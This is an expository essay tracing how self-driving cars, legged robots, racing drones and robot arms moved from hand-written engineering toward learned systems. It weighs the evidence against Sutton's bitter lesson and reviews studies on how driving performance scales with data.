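In 2004 DARPA, which sponsored the speech recognition competition in Sutton's essay, offered $1 million for a robot that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No entrant completed more than 5% of the course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the Stanford University car that won the second race, in October 2005.

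Stanley's software had about 30 modules. Engineers designed the overall system and used learning for particular jobs, including interpreting laser data. The software marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold such as 15 cm. But the points were measured at different moments, and an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. On the team's test data, this height rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

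The team wrote a statistical model of how this error grows with the time between two measurements, then tuned the model's settings from data. To collect the data, a person drove over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and the strips to either side as obstacles, which was only roughly true, and adjusted the settings to fit those labels. False alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. Both the hand-written model and the learned settings contributed to this drop, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

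Stanley also learned while racing. Its lasers detected obstacles about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought it would need to reach 35 mph to finish in time. So the software learned the colours of ground that the lasers had just shown to be safe, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead in the camera image. It could adjust from pavement to grass in less than a second.

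The engineers let this module affect Stanley's speed but not its steering, because a change of colour on flat ground is often harmless. If the module found less than 40 metres of clear road, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. A false alarm therefore only slowed the car briefly, but if the module missed a rock, hitting it at 35 mph could still have ended the race. A hand-written planner chose the path by comparing possible paths ten times a second and penalising those that hit obstacles, left the course or strayed from the middle of the road.

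Stanley finished in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes. The team estimated that without the learned camera module it would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. The laser tuning probably mattered more, since phantom obstacles could make the car steer off the road.

The desert course had no moving traffic, and Stanley could not have driven in traffic. In November 2007, DARPA's Urban Challenge put eleven robots in a mock town, where they had to merge, park, cross in front of oncoming cars to make turns, and wait their turn at stop signs. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won and Stanford's Junior came second.

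*Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) described a car that depended heavily on hand-written logic. A finite state machine, a set of driving modes with rules for switching between them, chose the type of manoeuvre. The organisers supplied a digital map of lanes and stop signs, which teams could improve by hand using an aerial photograph. Junior tracked other vehicles as moving rectangles with a position, heading, speed and size. This representation would leave out the half-open car door in the Santa Monica example. Junior worked well in the mock town, where the team knew of no instance of it hitting an obstacle.

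Boss took a similar approach. Urmson's *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* describes one planner for roads and another for open areas such as parking lots. Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev's *Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (2008) reports that Boss had driven itself for over 3,000 km. Hand-written logic suited this contest because a rule such as "whoever reached the junction first goes first" takes a few lines of code, whereas a neural network would have needed many recordings of junctions, which nobody had collected.

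Google hired from both teams when it started the project that became Waymo. Chris Urmson of Boss later led it, and Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov co-wrote the Junior paper. Waymo says the industry's early cars had separate specialised modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. Neural networks took over many of these jobs one at a time, but the interfaces between them were still made by hand. Waymo now calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says it became impossible to maintain at scale.

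### Copying drivers, second attempt

In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA returned to Pomerleau's idea in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They trained a convolutional network on about 72 hours of human driving to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, supplied the off-centre views that Pomerleau had made by shifting images, and software again calculated the steering needed to return to the lane.

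The network had about 27 million connections, more than 5,000 times as many as ALVINN's later version, and learned from over 800 times as much driving. One network could now handle highways, residential streets and unpaved roads in various weather. After 21 years, a great increase in computing power had removed Pomerleau's reason for abandoning ALVINN, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

NVIDIA's car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical test drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so 98% means a person took over about once every five minutes. RALPH's 98% matches this figure only by coincidence. It is a share of miles, mostly on highways, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which system kept its lane better. A person controlled the speed in both cars.

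Waymo researchers then tested copying on the harder problem of choosing a path through traffic. The network in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) only had to predict where a human driver would go next. Waymo's existing perception software supplied an overhead picture of the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, and a separate controller carried out the path the network chose. The network trained on about 30 million examples, taken from the equivalent of about 60 days of continuous driving, but copying them wasn't enough for complicated situations such as getting around a parked car.

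Small errors added up, as they had with ALVINN. A car whose heading is off by one degree is 1.7 metres out of place after 100 metres. Careful drivers seldom get into that position, so the network has few examples to copy, and its next error is likely to be larger.

The researchers therefore added artificial mistakes to the training data. They took a recorded trip, moved the car out of position partway along, and drew a smooth path back for the network to learn. Some of the altered trips ran into other vehicles or off the road, so they added penalties for those outcomes instead of training the network to copy everything in the examples. They also hid the car's recent movements in half of the examples to prevent causal confusion, such as learning to stop because the car was already slowing down rather than because of the stop sign.

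With these changes, the network drove a real car at Waymo's test site, but according to the paper it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

ChauffeurNet is good evidence that the kind of data matters as well as the amount, but it is weaker evidence about today's fleets. Elluswamy puts Tesla customers' driving at 500 years a day, about 3,000 times the driving in the whole ChauffeurNet training set. With that many drivers, some will drift out of position and recover.

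### Tesla and Wayve

Early versions of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, used neural networks to detect lanes and objects, and hand-written code to choose how the car should respond. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ for city driving. This is the largest removal of hand-written driving code that any company has announced. Tesla publishes few technical papers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the software's later improvement came from the new design and how much from better data and faster onboard computers.

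Wayve had few hand-engineered modules to remove. Kendall recalled, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that the company attacked the "classical robotics approach", which relied largely on such modules, in its first pitch to investors in 2017. Wayve uses a single model, a transformer, which is the kind of network behind chatbots. The company argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities because nobody has to rewrite rules or draw detailed maps for each one.

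Wayve's best-known evidence that its system can generalise to new cities is the Tokyo demonstration, which came four months after the company's first drive there. That speed would have been hard to match with a system like Junior, which needed a prepared map. But Britain and Japan both drive on the left, and a demonstration with a safety driver doesn't show how often the network would have crashed without one. A more informative test would report interventions per mile in a new city, first with no local data and then after each added batch. Waymo has also expanded to many cities with its maps and lidar, and Understanding AI judges Waymo's system "perfectly capable" of generalising to new ones.

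Wayve's design is slightly more complex than its pitch. In 2024 the company described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which it trains partly on simulated situations and which could take in extra kinds of sensor data. According to Understanding AI, this subsystem somewhat resembles the fast part of Waymo's system.

### Waymo's three large parts

In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, a single network built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a driving path, a list of objects and a sketch of the road layout. It handled complicated scenes better than a traditional modular system, but it judged exact positions poorly and needed too much computing power to run in a car. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

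The system in Waymo's commercial cars keeps a model like EMMA and adds a faster one beside it. It has three main parts:

- **The sensor fusion encoder** is the fast part. It matches lidar distances to camera pixels, adds radar, and locates each object in three dimensions. Dolgov's example of why speed matters is something appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter".
- **The driving vision-language model**, trained using Gemini, is the slow part. It interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash, and passes on hints about what they mean.
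- **The world decoder** combines the output of the other two and works out what the car should do.

Junior's programmers chose to represent each vehicle as a rectangle with a speed. Waymo's encoder still picks out separate objects, but it describes each one partly with a list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Understanding AI suspects that the method resembles one in a 2024 Waymo research paper, in which some of the numbers may reflect details such as the position of a pedestrian's head and legs. If so, the encoder can pass on information about a half-open door even if no one created a field for doors.

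This works because Waymo trains the three parts together, so errors in the decoder's choices are used to adjust which details the encoder keeps. This illustrates Anguelov's point that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. He said in a 2025 interview that the field had not agreed on whether a single component is best.

Understanding AI points out that Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's without the sensor fusion encoder, which Waymo could remove if it stopped being useful. Waymo's system would still differ in having lidar, maps and a separate layer that checks the model's plans.

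### How well this fits the bitter lesson

Over the long run, the history of self-driving cars fits the bitter lesson. The series of projects from Stanley and Junior to Waymo began with hand-written planners and rectangular models of other cars, and now uses a few large networks trained together. Tesla deleted most of its planning code. Nobody is moving back toward a car like Junior. Even Waymo, the company that argues hardest for engineered checks, says it wants to learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

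The timing fits the bitter lesson less well. By Sutton's account, learned methods should win out in only slightly more time than a typical project takes. ALVINN drove in the late 1980s, lost out to RALPH in 1995, and had no real successor on the road until 2016. Engineered systems won both of DARPA's races in between. In 2018, Waymo's researchers still rated conventional planning above their learned planner. A company that had relied entirely on a single network in 1995 would have gone out of business long before it could benefit from having chosen the right direction.

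The engineered systems also used general methods. Stanley's planner used search, which Sutton praises alongside learning. Dickmanns's cars improved as computers did, and by his count the available computing power rose about ten-thousandfold over two decades. The human knowledge was mostly in the models of roads and vehicles, the maps, and the penalties that determined what the planner avoided. Engineers have since moved some of that knowledge into training. Pomerleau's shifted images, NVIDIA's side cameras and ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes all add something engineers know about driving that the recordings leave out.

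This history is also hard to learn from because most of it comes from winners writing about themselves. In 2005, 195 teams registered for DARPA's race, 23 started and five finished. Thrun and colleagues credit Stanley's success to machine learning and extensive testing, which is plausible, but they could not check how many of the losing teams had done the same. The developers of VaMP, RALPH and NVIDIA's car reported the headline percentages themselves and also chose the roads.

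The commercial era has the same bias. Waymo's success makes engineered systems look good, but Uber and Cruise also built modular cars with lidar and maps, and both gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious crashes. Drive.ai, a start-up that instead promoted deep learning throughout its software, closed in 2019 and sold what was left to Apple. These companies also differed from Waymo in money, management and patience, so comparing the survivors with the failures cannot isolate the effect of the software design.

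## Robot arms, legged robots and racing drones

Robotics researchers can run a learned controller and a hand-written one on the same machine, so the comparison is fairer than one between driving companies. They can also let both controllers fail, because a walking robot that falls over or a drone that hits a gate usually needs a repair at most.

### Learning to walk in a simulator

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Engineers used to control such robots mainly with explicit physics models. One common design treats the robot as a single heavy point on a weightless leg. The controller uses this model to calculate where the next foot should land, plans a path for the foot, and corrects the joints whenever the foot strays from it. Each stage has a physical meaning, so engineers can tune it separately. But the simplified physics holds only for fairly gentle movements,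 and a new robot or manoeuvre can take months of work.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a small neural network instead, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The hard part was making the simulator realistic. Textbook physics describes ANYmal's rigid legs well, but not its motors, which have springs, delays and software. So the team recorded the real motors for less than four minutes and trained a second network to predict their torque. They also varied the simulated robot, using 30 versions whose parts differed in mass by up to 15%, so that the controller couldn't depend on exact values. No training run took longer than 11 hours on a desktop computer.

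On the real robot, the learned controller missed randomly chosen target speeds by 0.14 metres per second on average, compared with 0.23 for the best physics-based controller, and used a fifth less power. It raised ANYmal's top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. Another network, trained to get up after a fall, succeeded from all nine starting positions, one of them almost upside down. The team knew of no comparable robot that could do this.

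Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledged that physics-based control still had the best results on rough ground in 2019. Their method also depended on physics, since the simulator was mostly hand-written. When they replaced the learned motor model with a hand-written one, which they had tuned for more than a week, the resulting controller couldn't take a single step without falling. People also had to decide what to reward, which took about two days for walking and a week for getting up, because it was hard to write a formula that kept the robot from slamming its legs into the ground.

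In 2024 Boston Dynamics combined the two approaches in its robot dog Spot. A network trained in simulation chooses settings for a controller that still plans with a physics model.

Legged robots have improved quickly since then. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that only six of the 21 humanoids in a 2025 Beijing race finished, and that a year later a robot beat the human world record. Better motors and batteries may account for much of the improvement, so the results are weak evidence about learning.

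### Racing drones

In June 2022 a learned controller flew a drone around a course in Zurich faster than three champion pilots. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) points out that the controller had an advantage, because a motion-capture system in the arena tracked the drone's position almost exactly. Swift, the drone in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, had to estimate its position from its own camera and motion sensor.

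Swift is a modular system. One neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image. Conventional software combines these with the motion readings and a map of the track to estimate the drone's position. A second network turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The team trained it by reinforcement learning for 50 minutes in a simulator that ran 100 drones at once. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured the errors in the simulator's physics and position estimates, added those errors to the simulator and trained the network a little more.

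In simulation, the researchers compared Swift with a conventional method that calculates the fastest path in advance and steers along it. The conventional method flew the fastest lap with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but it couldn't finish a lap when there were realistic errors in either the physics model or the position estimate. Once the drone strays from the planned path, that path may no longer be the best way to the next gate.

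However, two other learned controllers, one trained only in ideal conditions and the other in randomly varied ones, failed the same tests. When the researchers gave every method the same measured position errors, all of them did better, but only Swift finished reliably. So learning beat planning here, but only after the team had measured the simulator's errors.

Swift then raced the three champions and won 15 of 25 races, with a best time half a second faster than any human's. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Swift was still the best racer there, even though it lost nearly a third of its races by crashing. It couldn't detect the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was far ahead or behind, whereas human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead.

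Swift also depended on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. It had never learned to recover from a crash. The human pilots could cope with changes in lighting and recover from crashes.

A later drone, MonoRace from Delft University of Technology, has dealt with part of this. It beat three former world champions, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. The race was in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and the organisers supplied the drones and designed the course, according to 张 (2026) in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. The Delft team therefore had to adapt to unfamiliar equipment and an unfamiliar place, although the course still consisted of gates.

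Neither ANYmal nor Swift needed data on the scale of a fleet. A few minutes of real recordings made the simulator accurate enough, and the rest of the experience came from simulation. These results fit Sutton's argument about computation much better than the case for collecting recordings. But they were possible because the main difficulty was modeling the machine's own body, which physics describes well. A simulator for city driving also has to reproduce what other people will do. Swift's four collisions with its opponents show what can go wrong when a system doesn't account for others.

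### Robot arms and hours of data

The argument about fleet data applies more closely to robot arms. A crumpled shirt is hard to simulate, and homes and workplaces contain a very wide variety of objects, so researchers have mostly relied on real recordings.

Google began in 2016 by training a model on about 800,000 attempts by up to 14 robot arms to pick objects out of bins. Its later RT models learned mainly by copying people. RT-1 (2022) learned from about 130,000 recordings of people operating robots remotely, and RT-2 (2023) started from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

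These datasets are small by current standards. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of object handling from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company, a robotics start-up, found that the model's error in predicting the next movement followed a scaling law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

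Here D is the amount of general training data, L is the error on a particular job after further training on that job, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. The value of α determines how much the error falls as D grows. If α were 0.1, a hypothetical value, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

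That formula describes an open-loop test. But Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, where more general training again led to more successes. Models with a billion adjustable numbers soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. The company also concluded that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume.

In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, a model trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices worn by people. The robot itself contributed only about an hour of practice for each task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), the company reported average success rates of 19% for a model without the general training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. The jump from 64% to 99% can't be credited to data alone, because GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and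 several other new techniques.

Half a million hours is about 57 years. Tesla's customers drive almost nine times that every day, by Elluswamy's figure of 500 years. If hours of recordings were the main constraint, driving should have been solved well before box folding.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

High success rates on practised tasks don't show how well a robot will do somewhere new. In Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence, another start-up, tested its model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects away or wiping up a spill, much better than its predecessors did. It also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms handling laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced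 human operators trying the task with those arms for the first time.

Gains therefore carry over to new places and machines, but with some loss of performance. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data it is hard to tell what is really new, because the data may already include something similar. The same difficulty applies to Wayve's demonstrations in new cities.

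Two of their experiments are directly relevant to fleet data. In one, they sorted recordings of people folding laundry by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models trained without labels could get worse as weaker recordings were added. Models that also received labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving, and at run time the researchers asked them for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. A carmaker could similarly label rolling stops as bad driving instead of deleting them. However, people had to supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes, as Brooks would have expected.

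In the other experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the data before training reduced performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. This supports Kendall's emphasis on variety over volume. It also suggests that data from a large fleet driving the same commuter routes may be less useful than the fleet's mileage implies.

Since then, robots have needed less and less practice for a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 59% success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration, and 83% after very brief training on five minutes of examples. The tasks included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

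General-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated robot models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above all of the dedicated models. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in such rankings. The result again seems to favor general methods, although these models control a robot by writing code for it. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best model fully finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the success rate would rise to about nine in ten if progress continued for a year at the pace seen since September.

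### What 99.9% would mean on the road

Success rates like these would be low for driving. A robot that succeeded in 99.9% of its one-minute tasks would fail once in 1,000 minutes, or about every 17 hours. A car that failed as often, at an average of 30 mph, would fail about every 500 miles.

| Success rate in one-minute tasks | Average time between failures | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 minutes | 2.5 miles |
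| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 50 miles |
| 99.9% | about 17 hours | 500 miles |
| 99.99% | about a week | 5,000 miles |
| 99.99999983% | 10 million hours | 300 million miles |

The last row is Mobileye's target for systems that let the driver look away. A robot with a 99.9% success rate would have to fail 600,000 times less often to meet it. Tesla's 2024 software, with a critical intervention about every ten hours, has an equivalent success rate of 99.83%, which would be excellent for a robot arm. At the same success rate, a robot doing shorter tasks fails more often. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so at a 99% success rate it fails about every 26 minutes, equivalent to 13 miles of driving.

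These distances are not crash rates, because most driving errors do no harm. If only one error in a thousand caused a crash, the 99.9% car would crash once every 500,000 miles. A robot can also fail a task just by being too slow or putting something in the wrong place. The comparison shows how far apart the two fields' standards are, but not how dangerous a robot's software would be in a car.

Robots can often try again, too. An arm that picks up a washer 90% of the time will succeed within three tries 99.9% of the time, provided the failures are independent. GEN-1 recovers from a bad grip on a washer by putting the washer down or using its other hand. If that doesn't work, a person can step in. A company quoted by Physical Intelligence has a remote team that helps its order-packing robots, and it says a better model reduces the team's fatigue, among other benefits. A car that fails to brake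 for a child can't try again, and remote staff can't react in time.

Long runs without a failure provide somewhat stronger evidence. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about a one in 70 million chance of doing that, so GEN-1 must be considerably more than 99% reliable at this task. But a robot that failed once in 600 attempts would still have a 5% chance of such a run. Even if each attempt took a full minute, that failure rate would correspond to only 300 miles of driving per failure. If the company filmed several runs and published the best, the true failure rate could be higher. Packing the same blocks repeatedly also provides little evidence about the long tail.

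Industrial robots, which learn less than other robots, have the longest record of reliability. Generalist notes that they have been fast and dependable since the 1960s because engineers tightly control their surroundings. Driverless services have some of this control when they limit cars to certain streets, but they cannot keep children out of those streets.

Robotics therefore strongly supports learning as a source of ability, at least where robots can practice with little risk or expense, or where a simulator is good enough. It offers almost no evidence on whether a learned system can reach the failure rates that driving requires, or on how anyone would prove that it had. A company whose robots fold boxes has little reason to pay for millions of hours of testing, because a bad fold ruins only one box.

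Generalist's GEN-1 sometimes improvises in ways that nobody trained it to, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents. The company calls this a strength and at times a liability. Testing only for success would miss the liability, and Generalist says that defining success for a robot may depend even more on what it should not do.

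## Experiments on how driving improves with more data

Generalist's formula for robot arms has no lower limit, so with enough data the predicted error falls to almost nothing. Researchers who fit the same kind of curve to driving often have to add a term:

y = e + b·x^c

Here x is the amount of training data, y is the error on driving that the network has never seen, and e, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Since c is negative, b·x^c shrinks as x grows, and y falls towards e, the error that would remain with unlimited data. Part of this remaining error may come from real unpredictability. For example, a driver at a fork can go left or right, and no amount of data will let the network predict which. The rest may arise because the network is too small or receives too little information about the scene.

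The floor affects how much a large fleet helps. With no floor and c at -0.4, a company with a thousand times as many recordings as its rival would have a sixteenth of the rival's error. Close to a floor, the same thousandfold lead might cut the error by only a few percent.

### From 16 hours to 8,192

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how driving performance changes with more training data at NVIDIA. They trained the same network on increasing amounts of driving data, doubling from 16 hours to 8,192, recorded in more than ten countries. The test drives came from different regions than the training drives, so the network couldn't score well by remembering a street.

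The network was deliberately simple. In the main experiment, it received one picture from the front camera, the car's current motion, and an instruction such as an upcoming left turn, and it output a single path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured how far the end of that path was from where the human driver had gone. The average error was still falling at the largest amount of training data used, from 94 cm with 4,096 hours to 91 cm with 8,192 hours.

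They fitted the formula on a scale where the largest error equals 1, and got e = 0.543, b = 1.358 and c = -0.396. At 8,192 hours, b·x^c is 0.0383, so the total error, y = e + b·x^c, is 0.5813. The floor, e, makes up about 93% of that. Each doubling of the data removes 24% of the error above the floor, so the gains shrink as that part shrinks. Going from 16 to 32 hours cuts the total error by 11%, while going from 8,192 to 16,384 cuts it by 1.6%.

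To find how much data a given improvement needs, one solves the formula for x:

x = ((y - e) / b)^(1/c)

For 1% less error, y has to fall to 0.5755. That gives x ≈ 12,400 hours, or about 4,200 more than the researchers had. Their own figures, which differ a little because the printed constants are rounded, are in the first three rows of this table:

| Reduction in error from the 8,192-hour level | Extra hours of driving |
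|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |
| 6.6% | unlimited |

Tesla's customers drive 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half, based on Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day. If the formula held for Tesla's software, everything they recorded after that would reduce the error by less than two more percentage points. The formula may also underestimate how much data is needed. When the researchers fitted it only to the sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually required 8,192.

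This floor came partly from the small network's limited ability to learn from the data. Naumann and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network, which had 31.5 million adjustable numbers instead of 18.4 million. It matched the smaller network's best error after only about 3,000 hours of data. This is encouraging for anyone who trusts in scale, but it also means that a company needs a larger network as well as more recordings to get the benefit.

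The average error mostly reflects lane keeping, which makes up about 92% of the recordings. With 8,192 hours of data, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.73 metres for turns. In a test with 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras improved predictions for turns and lane changes by 4–5% but hardly changed the overall average.

### One kilometre

Naumann and colleagues then let the networks drive in a simulator. They chose two highway scenes with very little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane, and measured the average distance it drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h.

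The networks trained on 8,192 hours had 32 times as much data as those trained on 256 hours. Their prediction error was about 16% lower by the fitted formula, but they got no further. The researchers tried altering the training pictures to look more like the simulator's and enlarging the part of the network that plans the path, but neither change helped.

The paper attributes this partly to the problem Pomerleau had with ALVINN, since more hours of good driving add few examples of returning to the middle of the lane. It recommends adding examples of recovery, or training the network in closed loop so that it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. NVIDIA's 2016 car, trained on 72 hours of data with side cameras supplying off-centre views, needed a person to take over only about every five minutes on real roads. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest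 that the content of the recordings mattered more here than the quantity.

### Half a million hours at Waymo

In the same year, Waymo researchers reported a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 55 times as much as NVIDIA's largest set. Like ChauffeurNet, their networks worked from the output of existing perception software, not from camera images. This output gave the position, size and speed of each road user, the lines on the road and the state of the traffic lights. From five seconds of history, a network predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It predicted one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.

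The researchers wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. A bigger network needs more computation for each example, so it learns from fewer examples with the same total computation. They trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to find the size with the lowest error for each of seven fixed amounts of computation.

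The best network size grew roughly as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the computing budget. With ten times the computation, the ideal network is about 4.3 times larger and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples.

Fleet data could still be valuable, because the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation, and so needed far more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network has to be trained on a lot of it to cover the less common manoeuvres. They suggest collecting more data or choosing it better. Small networks are also useful because they can run quickly on a car's own computer.

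Waymo's error curve also flattened towards a floor, and the formula fitted much better with the extra constant. The researchers couldn't tell whether the floor came from real unpredictability, the limited data, the heavy overlap between examples (they took a new one every 1.5 seconds from the same recording), or the basic description of the scene that the network receives. If the scene description is the cause, Waymo has measured the error caused by a narrow interface between perception and planning, and more hours of data won't remove it.

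In the closed-loop test, each network received a route and drove through 30-second simulated scenes, chosen to be varied and interesting. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the software drew 128 possible paths from the network and picked one that agreed well with the rest, slightly favoring paths that made more progress. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

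The number of failures fell as training computation grew, along a curve much like the one for prediction error. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* concludes that more data and computation can improve driving in the real world. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment tested driving only in simulation. Network size and data also increased together, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of more data alone.

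In a smaller experiment in the same paper, researchers trained networks only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, leaving out the cars' own driving. These networks could still predict what a Waymo car would do, and ten observed miles were about as useful as two or three miles of the car's own driving. A fleet can therefore gather training data from every vehicle its cameras can follow, as well as from its own customers' driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, though, and a car with poorer sensors might learn less from the traffic around it.

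### Why the simulated results disagree

Earlier studies had often found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results. Baniodeh and colleagues pointed out that those studies compared networks of different designs, so several things changed at once, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. Differences in design can't explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they added data. The Waymo and NVIDIA experiments differ in at least three other ways.

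One difference is the networks' input. NVIDIA's networks worked from images, and a simulator's images never look quite like a real camera's. A network can drive off the road because it misinterprets the simulated asphalt, and training it on more recordings of real asphalt may not fix that. Waymo's networks received positions and speeds in the same format in training and in simulation, so this problem didn't arise.

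The choice of scenes matters too. The paper doesn't report where the cars left the road, but on two stretches of highway, a single awkward bend could stop nearly every network at about the same place. The average distance then couldn't rise much until a network got past that bend. A large and varied set of scenes contains problems ranging from easy to hard, so a network that improves a little will solve a few more of them.

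What each team counted as failure may matter most. Anyone would count leaving the road as a failure, but two of Waymo's three conditions measure whether the car makes the same progress as a human driver, which is close to what the networks were trained to do. A network that predicts people better will almost automatically fail those two conditions less often. The published curve shows only total failures, so it could have fallen steeply even if collisions hardly changed. The progress conditions could also count a car as failing if it drove very slowly past a school where the recorded driver had not slowed down.

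Another explanation, which has been tested, is that NVIDIA's network gave only one answer per picture. If half the drivers in the training data pass a parked truck on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average error runs into the back of the truck. Waymo's networks learned the probability of each movement, so they could represent both choices.

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, compared the two kinds of planner directly in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* They used the CARLA driving simulator and five training sets, each about twice the size of the last. The single-answer planner was slightly better with little data, but improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The other was a diffusion planner, which refines random noise step by step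 into a path, so it can go left on one run and right on another. It kept improving at the same rate up to the largest set. Nobody seems to have rerun NVIDIA's experiment with a diffusion planner, but this result is evidence against treating the 256-hour plateau as a general limit on learning from recordings.

Holtz and colleagues also showed that driving can improve substantially with almost no change in open-loop prediction error. Their network turned its camera images into a detailed overhead map of 10,000 cells. When they cut off the edges of this map and merged the rest into 375 larger patches, the car completed 57% of the test routes instead of 36%, but its open-loop error only fell from 1.45 metres to 1.43. The researchers suspect that the detailed map let the planner rely on irrelevant landmarks memorised in training.

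The best model completed about 73% of 220 short routes, and it ran red lights in 19% of its failed runs. It learned to drive from a hand-written program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic, so increasing the training data did not require a fleet.

### Choosing which recordings to add

In an earlier study from China, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) also found a split between open-loop and closed-loop results, and went on to ask which data to add. They worked with the carmaker Li Auto and used ONE-Drive, a collection of about 30,000 hours of driving in 4 million short examples. Prediction error fell in proportion to x^-0.188, where x is the amount of data, or by about 12% for each doubling, with no sign of levelling off. In simulation, the car's scores for efficiency and for following its route kept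 rising, but its safety score rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Its score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly.

The researchers sorted the driving into 23 types of scene and picked two in which the network did badly. One was a kind of lane change near a side road, with 4,972 examples among 2 million. They raised that number to 21,836 while keeping the total at 2 million, and the error for this type of scene fell from 79 cm to 53 cm. The other was a move from a side road onto a main one, with only 643 examples. Raising that number to 2,569 cut the error from 79 cm to 59 cm.

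If the first type of scene improved only at the average rate, achieving the same gain with random additions would take more than eight times as much data, or over 14 million extra examples. Choosing which examples to add achieved it with fewer than 17,000. The researchers measured this gain only in open loop, so it may not carry over fully to driving.

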